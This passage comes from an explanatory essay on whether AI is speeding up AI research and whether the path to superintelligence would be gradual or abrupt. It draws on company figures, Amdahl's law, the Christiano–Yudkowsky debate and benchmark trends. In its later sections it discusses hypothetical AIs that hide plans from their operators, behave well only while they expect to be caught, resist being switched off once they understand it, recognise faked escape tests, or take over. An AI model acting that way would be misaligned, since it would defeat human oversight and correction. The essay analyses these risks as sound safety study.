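| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

With differences this large, the overall success rate can rise just because the mix of tasks changes. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and the code for running models, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to three fifths, the overall rate rises from 36% to 57% even if the agents don't improve at either. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI cautions that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise.

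People have also disagreed about whether OpenAI's data show much of a rise. In September, before the update, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that OpenAI's chart of results on real research tasks was flat. The November figures count against a flat trend since then, but the tasks also changed, so the figures can't show how much results would have improved on the original tasks.

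Usage has grown even faster than success. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. This measures an input to research rather than its output. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too, which alone could have allowed more experiments.

In a survey, 101 members of OpenAI's research staff said what share of their team's headcount they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40%. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, this implies that six people with agents can do about as much as ten without, so agents make each person roughly 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, which probably made the answers less careful. Still, 1.7 is far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's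 staff reported a few months earlier.

### How a tenfold gain becomes a 1.6-fold gain

Both companies' staff could be right that AI makes parts of their work many times faster while the whole speeds up far less. Suppose that coding takes 40% of the time in a research project, and AI makes it ten times as fast. The other 60% takes as long as before:

- New time: 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64 of the old time
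- Speed-up: 1/0.64 ≈ 1.6

More generally, if AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, the speed-up of the whole is:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f at 0.4, faster coding soon stops helping:

| Speed-up in coding | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 times |
| 10 times | 1.56 times |
| 52 times | 1.65 times |
| Coding takes no time at all | 1.67 times |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Going from 10 times to 52 times as fast makes the project only about 5% faster, even though it looks like a huge advance on a chart.

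Faster coding can make other steps take longer. Suppose that reviewing code took 10% of the original time, and that people now have three times as much code to review. As shares of the original time, coding now takes 4%, review 30% and everything else 50%. The total is 84%, so the project is only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as the company produces more code, and that its staff have far more ideas and projects than it can pursue. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

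The calculation can also underestimate the benefit, because it assumes that people keep doing the same projects in the same way. When coding takes less time, researchers can switch to approaches that need more code and less of something else. For example, they may run a simulation they wouldn't have had time to build before, instead of arguing about which of two designs is better.

### Whether research as a whole has sped up

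In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. A doubling would mean a year's progress every six months, so research could still be 1.3 or even 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI.

How close Anthropic is to doubling its overall progress depends on how much researchers' productivity gains speed up research. Anthropic has estimated that a doubling would take about ten times the productivity gain it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically* disputes this. If the observed gain is fourfold, Anthropic's estimate implies that researchers would have to work 40 times as fast to double progress. Redwood thinks that such a speedup would far more than double it, and guesses that about 5 times would be enough.

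A rough model, which neither side uses, shows how much this matters. Suppose that when researchers work g times as fast, overall progress becomes g^k times as fast, with k fixed. On Anthropic's estimate, 40^k = 2, so k is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain for researchers makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. On Redwood's, 5^k = 2, so k is about 0.43, and the same gain makes progress 1.8 times as fast. Redwood's title suggests that Redwood also doubts the fourfold gain. If the gain is smaller, the speed-up is smaller on either estimate.

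A speed-up of this size doesn't mean the process sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for that, which would put Burtsev's R below 1.

Their conclusion is probably the best available answer, but it's hard to check. Burtsev points out that current tests measure what AI can do on research tasks, but not how a better AI changes the productivity of later AI development. Finding that out would require following the effects through several generations of models. Burtsev also shows that a process that has only just begun to amplify itself would be hard to distinguish from ordinary acceleration. Genewein and colleagues say that the automation of AI research "has only just begun" and that nobody knows when bottlenecks will start to slow it down.

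### What people still contribute

OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the core ideas behind two recent models. Those who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. As Infobae reports, one credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are recollections, and it's often hard to say who first had an idea in a long conversation, even one between two people.

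One of the researchers had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Anthropic argues that keeping it may not matter much, because breakthroughs in AI come years apart. It says most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that Claude is good at this work. Anthropic may be right about execution, but somebody still has to decide which of many possible fixes is worth an expensive experiment, and both companies say people are still better at this.

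The loop can become self-sustaining with people still in it, however. In Burtsev's model, almost all the gains from better AI can carry over to the next system if human researchers evaluate and use the AI's work efficiently. A process without people could do worse if many of its results failed their tests or were never used in the next model.

If an AI with roughly today's mix of abilities somehow took over the world, it would still need people to choose its experiments. But an AI capable of taking over might well no longer need that help. It would probably also be the product of many rounds of AI-assisted research, so AI could already have been helping to build better AI for years, under human direction, before any AI took over.

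## Whether the passage to superintelligence would be continuous

If the passage to superintelligence were continuous, the AI would go through every intermediate level of ability, however briefly. Strictly speaking, software never improves this way, because each version replaces the last in a single step, so the practical question is whether any step would be far larger than earlier progress had led people to expect. Years of AI-assisted research could still end in such a step, or could speed up until nobody had time to respond to each improvement.

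### Jumps, speed and sudden effects

People who argue about this often treat three questions as one, though their answers can differ: whether an AI's ability grows without jumps, whether it grows fast, and whether its effects on the world come suddenly.

Progress can come in jumps and still be slow overall. According to Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), a review of past technologies for the research group AI Impacts, the record height for a structure took seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13. Then the Egyptians built the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, and about a century later another pyramid reached 146.5. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

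Progress can also be continuous and very fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points next to it, but nobody would want to ski down. Suppose that an AI's ability first doubles in 12 months, and that each later doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so the time needed halves every two doublings:

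| Doubling | Time it takes | Total time so far | Ability compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 2 times |
| 4th | 4.2 months | 31 months | 16 times |
| 7th | 1.5 months | 37 months | 128 times |
| 10th | 16 days | 40 months | 1,024 times |

The AI passes through every level of ability, but half of the total gain comes in the last 16 days. Someone who tested it once a year would find that it had 2, then about 6, then about 68 times its original ability, and might mistake the last result for a breakthrough.

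Growth like this is hyperbolic, meaning the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. If the pattern continued, the quantity would double infinitely many times within 41 months. Genewein and colleagues point out that frictions usually slow real systems long before then, so the curve flattens into an S shape.

Effects can be sudden even when ability grows steadily. In 1903, the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, close to the average speed of the fastest ocean liners a few years later. But it couldn't cross the Atlantic, so it had no effect on the record for the fastest crossing. Aeroplanes gained speed and range over the next 16 years, and when one had the range to cross non-stop, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the record-holding ship. Grace explains that years of small gains in speed affected the record all at once.

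Taking over the world could be a similar threshold. An AI that could defeat all but one government might be almost as capable as an AI that could defeat them all, but only the second could become a singleton. Chance could matter too. Takahashi argues that a slight lead in prediction isn't normally decisive, because many problems need far more computing power for each small gain in foresight. But an AI might use a temporary lead to get better technology or more resources before its rivals caught up, and so make the lead permanent.

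### Christiano's case for gradual change

"Takeoff" is the usual word for the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards.

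He argues that people will build a slightly worse AI before they build an incredibly intelligent one. He thinks the slightly worse AI would transform the world too, with almost as much economic growth and military power, so the incredibly intelligent one would arrive in a world that was already changing very quickly. He also expects developers to aim directly at making AI useful, and thinks progress tends to be steadier on whatever people are trying to improve.

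*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one third. He also doesn't think that gradual change would leave much time. *RE discussion of gradual-ness, continuity, early practice, etc.* quotes him as saying that AI will probably take years rather than decades to go from having a large impact to transforming the world unrecognisably, and that it might take only months.

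Tom Davidson estimated the length of takeoff in more detail in 2023. He measured it from the time when AI could do 20% of the world's cognitive work to the time when it could do all of it. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he also gives figures for AI research alone. All of them assume that AGI arrives by 2100:

| Length of takeoff | Chance, for all cognitive work | Chance, for AI research |
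|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | Not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

The figures differ because Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive work, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research, so the remaining steps would go faster. These are one person's judgements, and he calls the three-month figure especially unreliable.

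Christiano's prediction and most of these estimates concern work or output, which only partly reflect what the best AI can do. Companies might take years to adopt a system after a leap in its ability, and the economy would then grow smoothly despite it. If world output doubled in one year without first doubling over four, Christiano's prediction would be wrong, but AI's ability could still have grown without a jump.

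### How often technologies jump

Researchers can check how common large jumps have been in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump came 95 years early.

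The group examined 38 trends. In 20 of them, it found at least one jump of ten years or more, and in 15 at least one of a century or more. Many of the trends were too noisy or short for anyone to be sure what to expect next. When the researchers counted only clear departures from a trend, they found ten events that caused a jump of at least a century:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it
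- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War
- the first intercontinental ballistic missiles
- a superconductor that worked at unusually high temperatures

These events affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. The researchers chose trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. On average, large, clear jumps accounted for about 14% of a trend's progress.

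The size of a jump depends on what people measure. Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message across the Atlantic was by ship, which took more than a week. The first telegraph cable could carry 98 words in 16 hours, and the study counts this as a jump of 2,085 years for a short message. A ship would still have been faster for a message longer than about 1,400 words.

Whether progress counts as continuous also depends on the curve that people expect. If ships were expected to grow at a steady rate, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But the British navy's ships had been growing along a more nearly hyperbolic curve, and by that measure the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. On that curve, ships would have become infinitely large in the late 1860s, but apparently no one built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. This is a good reason to be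 careful with hyperbolic forecasts of AI.

Some of the results fit Christiano's view. Features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. Features that weren't the main point of a technology also jumped more often than overall performance did. We would expect this if progress were steadier on the things people care about most, although Grace lists the effect of effort as a question that still needs checking.

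The study includes only two AI trends. The researchers found no jump of ten years or more in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a competition in 2012. They had only two years of earlier results to compare AlexNet with. Ten years is also a very high threshold for AI. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are only three and a half years apart, so a system could improve on its predecessor by more than the whole difference between them and still not count as a jump.

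Of the 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as one of the changes. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs more work, but if the pattern holds for AI, a sudden jump might be the start of much faster progress.

### Yudkowsky's case for abrupt gains

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky goes through Christiano's essay passage by passage and gives his objections. He accepts that every powerful AI will have a slightly weaker predecessor. For example, an hour before physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, their reactor was almost able to sustain one. But he denies that a slightly weaker predecessor must have almost the same effects.

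Two systems can share most of their technology but differ greatly in ability. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, relied largely on existing techniques, but it played better than the trend in earlier programs predicted. The effect of a gain in ability can also depend on thresholds in the world. An AI that could hide only 95% of a plan from its operators would have good reason to wait, whereas one that could hide all of it might act. But designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would make little difference if approval still took months.

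Yudkowsky also thinks self-improvement could create a gap between one generation of AI and the next. A company might use an AI for small experiments, then let its successor redesign itself with ten times the computing power. He offers this as one possible story and says his view doesn't depend on its details. He expects world output to grow at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone, without explosive growth first.

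Of these arguments, only the one about AlphaGo clearly concerns a jump in ability. Hidden plans and slow approvals make an AI's effects sudden, while self-improvement could make growth very fast without a jump. Someone could accept that an AI would wait until it could hide its plans completely and still think that its skill at hiding them had grown smoothly. Such waiting would count against Christiano's prediction about the economy, but not against the claim that ability grows without jumps.

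Yudkowsky's main evidence for a jump in ability comes from evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that abilities can change very quickly when they aren't being selected for. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expects it to grow more evenly in AI.

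Yudkowsky answers that evolution had to produce humans by adding fairly few genes to an ape, so some small changes to a mind must make it capable in a huge range of new areas, whatever it was selected for. This is a good argument, but it doesn't establish how soon AI researchers would find such a change, or how many weaker versions they would find first. The gap between living species is also a poor guide to the size of the steps, because many species between the first upright apes and modern humans are extinct and nobody can test how capable they were.

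Even a new approach to AI might not produce a superintelligence immediately. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* expects any new approach to take time to pass through the human range of ability, starting with expensive systems on very large computers. The commenter expects somebody to use such a system to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Genewein and colleagues add that AI training has become more efficient largely through many small changes, rather than through a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Neither point rules out an unusually large breakthrough.

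### The sharp left turn

In 2022, Soares described another way an AI's ability could take off, which he calls a "sharp left turn". At some point, an AI starts to do very well in areas far from its training, and it masters subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone. Humans similarly landed on the Moon even though evolution had never selected their ancestors for building rockets.

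A large jump in ability doesn't require repeated self-improvement. Humans left other animals far behind without being able to redesign their own brains. Soares thinks many different training methods would lead to general ability, because the same ways of thinking are useful for almost any goal. He sees nothing similar that would lead an AI towards the goals its developers want.

Soares therefore expects safety measures to fail at the same time as the AI's abilities leap forward. Evolution gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which led them to have children. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't make it their overriding goal, and some invented condoms. An AI might likewise let people switch it off throughout its training, then resist once it understood what being switched off would mean for its goals.

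As evidence of a sharp change, Soares cites how far humans exceed other animals in air speed and altitude. That change was very abrupt on the timescale of evolution, but the records are less dramatic on a human timescale. Between 1903 and 1976, AI Impacts found only one jump in aircraft speed worth more than ten years of progress, and it was worth 19 years. Altitude supports Soares better, with six such jumps since 1783, including one of more than a thousand years for an early balloon. An AI that spread into new areas as quickly as humans did might still give people years to watch it happen.

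Soares admits that he expects little new evidence before the turn, so people who doubt it now may go on doubting it until it is too late. But he says he could change his mind if researchers understood intelligence better, or if AIs passed certain thresholds of ability without the turn happening. Others have argued that alignment generalises further than capabilities. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AIs will act on their own and how much people will supervise them, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

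### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

Researchers once thought they had found many small jumps in the abilities of language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance but larger ones did well. The smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, got almost no three-digit sums right. Wei and colleagues warned that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

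A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way researchers scored the tasks often produced the jump. Suppose that an answer has ten digits, that the model is equally likely to get each one right, and that it earns a point only if all ten are correct. Its chance of success is the chance for one digit raised to the tenth power:

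| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a long answer earns credit only when every part is right, a model whose accuracy on each part rises steadily from 50% to 70% seems to learn almost nothing, and then appears to learn the whole task between 80% and 99%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, several of the sudden jumps in ability became smooth improvements.

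Later work still found abilities that appeared suddenly. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction reached a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that training weaker models directly on a task could make the ability appear earlier. They used this to predict when stronger models would gain the ability without that extra training. An ability can therefore appear quite suddenly on a particular task while the model's text prediction improves smoothly, and people can sometimes predict when it will appear.

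### What the measurements show

The best evidence about recent progress comes from measures that cover a wide range of difficulty, such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reports that the highest score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives the newer model 167. That is about 16 points a year, so the rate has been fairly steady since it rose in 2024.

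This looks like a change of pace without a large jump, but the index is only as reliable as its benchmarks. As with chess ratings, the choice of scale also affects how steady the progress looks, though a real jump would still be a jump on any scale that smoothly stretched or squeezed the scores.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

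The trend is very fast, but it can no longer show whether progress is smooth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) says figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. If one later model could do 20 hours of work and another a month's, METR couldn't reliably tell them apart with this measure.

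Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much more steeply. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the foundation reported that the best score among leading AI models was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on September 3, or 99.9% with a different harness.

The reason for caution is the same as with the ten-digit answers. If a puzzle required 50 correct decisions in a row, a model that got each one right 90% of the time would solve about 0.5% of the puzzles. At 97.6%, it would solve about 30%, and at 99.1%, about 63%. The real scoring is more complicated, but this compounding could produce most of the rise. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 0.9% in under six months would still be remarkable progress.

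Scores on a benchmark can also rise steeply because its tasks are all about equally difficult. Suppose a high jumper improves by one centimetre a month, and a test consists of a hundred bars set between 2.00 and 2.05 metres. The jumper can't clear any of them until reaching 2.00 metres, then clears them all within five months. To show a sudden increase in the underlying ability, researchers would need tests with both easier and harder tasks, and repeated results from closely spaced versions of the same system. The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from different companies' models, months apart.

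The measurements therefore suggest that progress has been fast and has sped up at least once. They show no clear sign of a jump in general ability, but they cover systems that people designed with AI's help. In Burtsev's model, even the start of self-amplification wouldn't look like a jump.

### Whether gradual progress would be safer

If ability grows without jumps, people can test each AI before they build a slightly stronger one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that this wouldn't solve the main problem. At some point, an AI will be able to take over the world for the first time. Until then, people can survive the failure of a safeguard, find out what went wrong and try again. After that, one failure could kill everyone, so the safeguards must work on the first AI that could take over, even if ability has grown gradually.

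*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes how the book compares progress toward superintelligence to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each step up brings a greater reward, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see where it is. A comment on *A non-review* sums up the argument about gradual progress: "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them."

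Yudkowsky's example of the hidden plan explains why earlier tests might mislead people. An AI that expected to be caught would behave well, and its operators might conclude that their training had worked. A slightly more capable AI with the same goals could act on them because it didn't expect to be caught. The tests on the weaker AI would then have given the wrong answer, despite the tiny difference in ability.

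In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Collier is unconvinced that people would get only one chance. If AI improves gradually, researchers can try their methods on systems almost as capable as the dangerous ones and correct the methods that fail. The argument that people would get only one chance would be much more persuasive if weak systems became overwhelmingly powerful in one leap.

The *Non-review* makes the related objection that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft, but not the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned safely. It also says that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a single threshold beyond which everything is lost. This experience is some evidence, but it comes from systems that couldn't have taken over the world, so it can't settle what would happen with one that could.

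Gradual progress could also change how AI is built. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with techniques like today's, but doubts that this justifies the book's title, which doesn't limit the claim to such techniques. If developers spent years with increasingly capable AIs, they might no longer be using today's techniques by the time they built superintelligence.

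Both sides can be partly right, because a safeguard could fail for two reasons. The AI might be so capable that the safeguard no longer works, or it might have an opportunity that no earlier AI had. Gradual progress reduces the risk from unfamiliar ability but does much less about the new opportunity. Suppose that the risk from ability is 40% after a large jump and 2% after a small step, and that the risk from opportunity is 20% in either case. If the two risks are independent, the chance that the safeguards hold is:

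- After a large jump: 0.60 × 0.80 = 48%
- After a small step: 0.98 × 0.80 = 78%

With these invented figures, gradual progress cuts the risk of failure by more than half, from 52% to 22%, but even perfectly smooth progress couldn't bring it below 20%. To reduce it further, developers would have to test how an AI behaves when it believes it could escape or seize control. They could fake such opportunities, but an AI capable of using a real one might also be good at recognising a fake. The most important disagreement here is probably about how well these tests would work, and measuring how smoothly ability grows won't resolve it.

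Speed matters as well. In the example at the start, the last three doublings take about ten weeks in total. A team that needed three months to test an AI and correct its safeguards wouldn't finish one round before ability had grown eightfold. The team would have had plenty of time earlier, when the AI was far less capable and testing it was perhaps less informative. The team could use AI to speed up the testing, but then it would have to trust another system.

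*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a case for starting early and moving gradually, which its authors consider stronger than they first expected. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues, with less confidence, that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well, but not safer in every respect, since AI would already have caused massive economic and social changes before it became superhuman. A slow takeoff could also produce several powerful AIs with different goals, in which case safeguards would have to work for more than one of them.

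For people, the critical moment would be the takeover, which might come well before superintelligence. If an AI like Sable had already taken control, people would have no further chance to correct its goals, even if its passage to superintelligence were slow and continuous. Small steps would still help the AI test its own successors, but when it first built one that could overthrow it, it too could lose the chance to correct that successor's goals.
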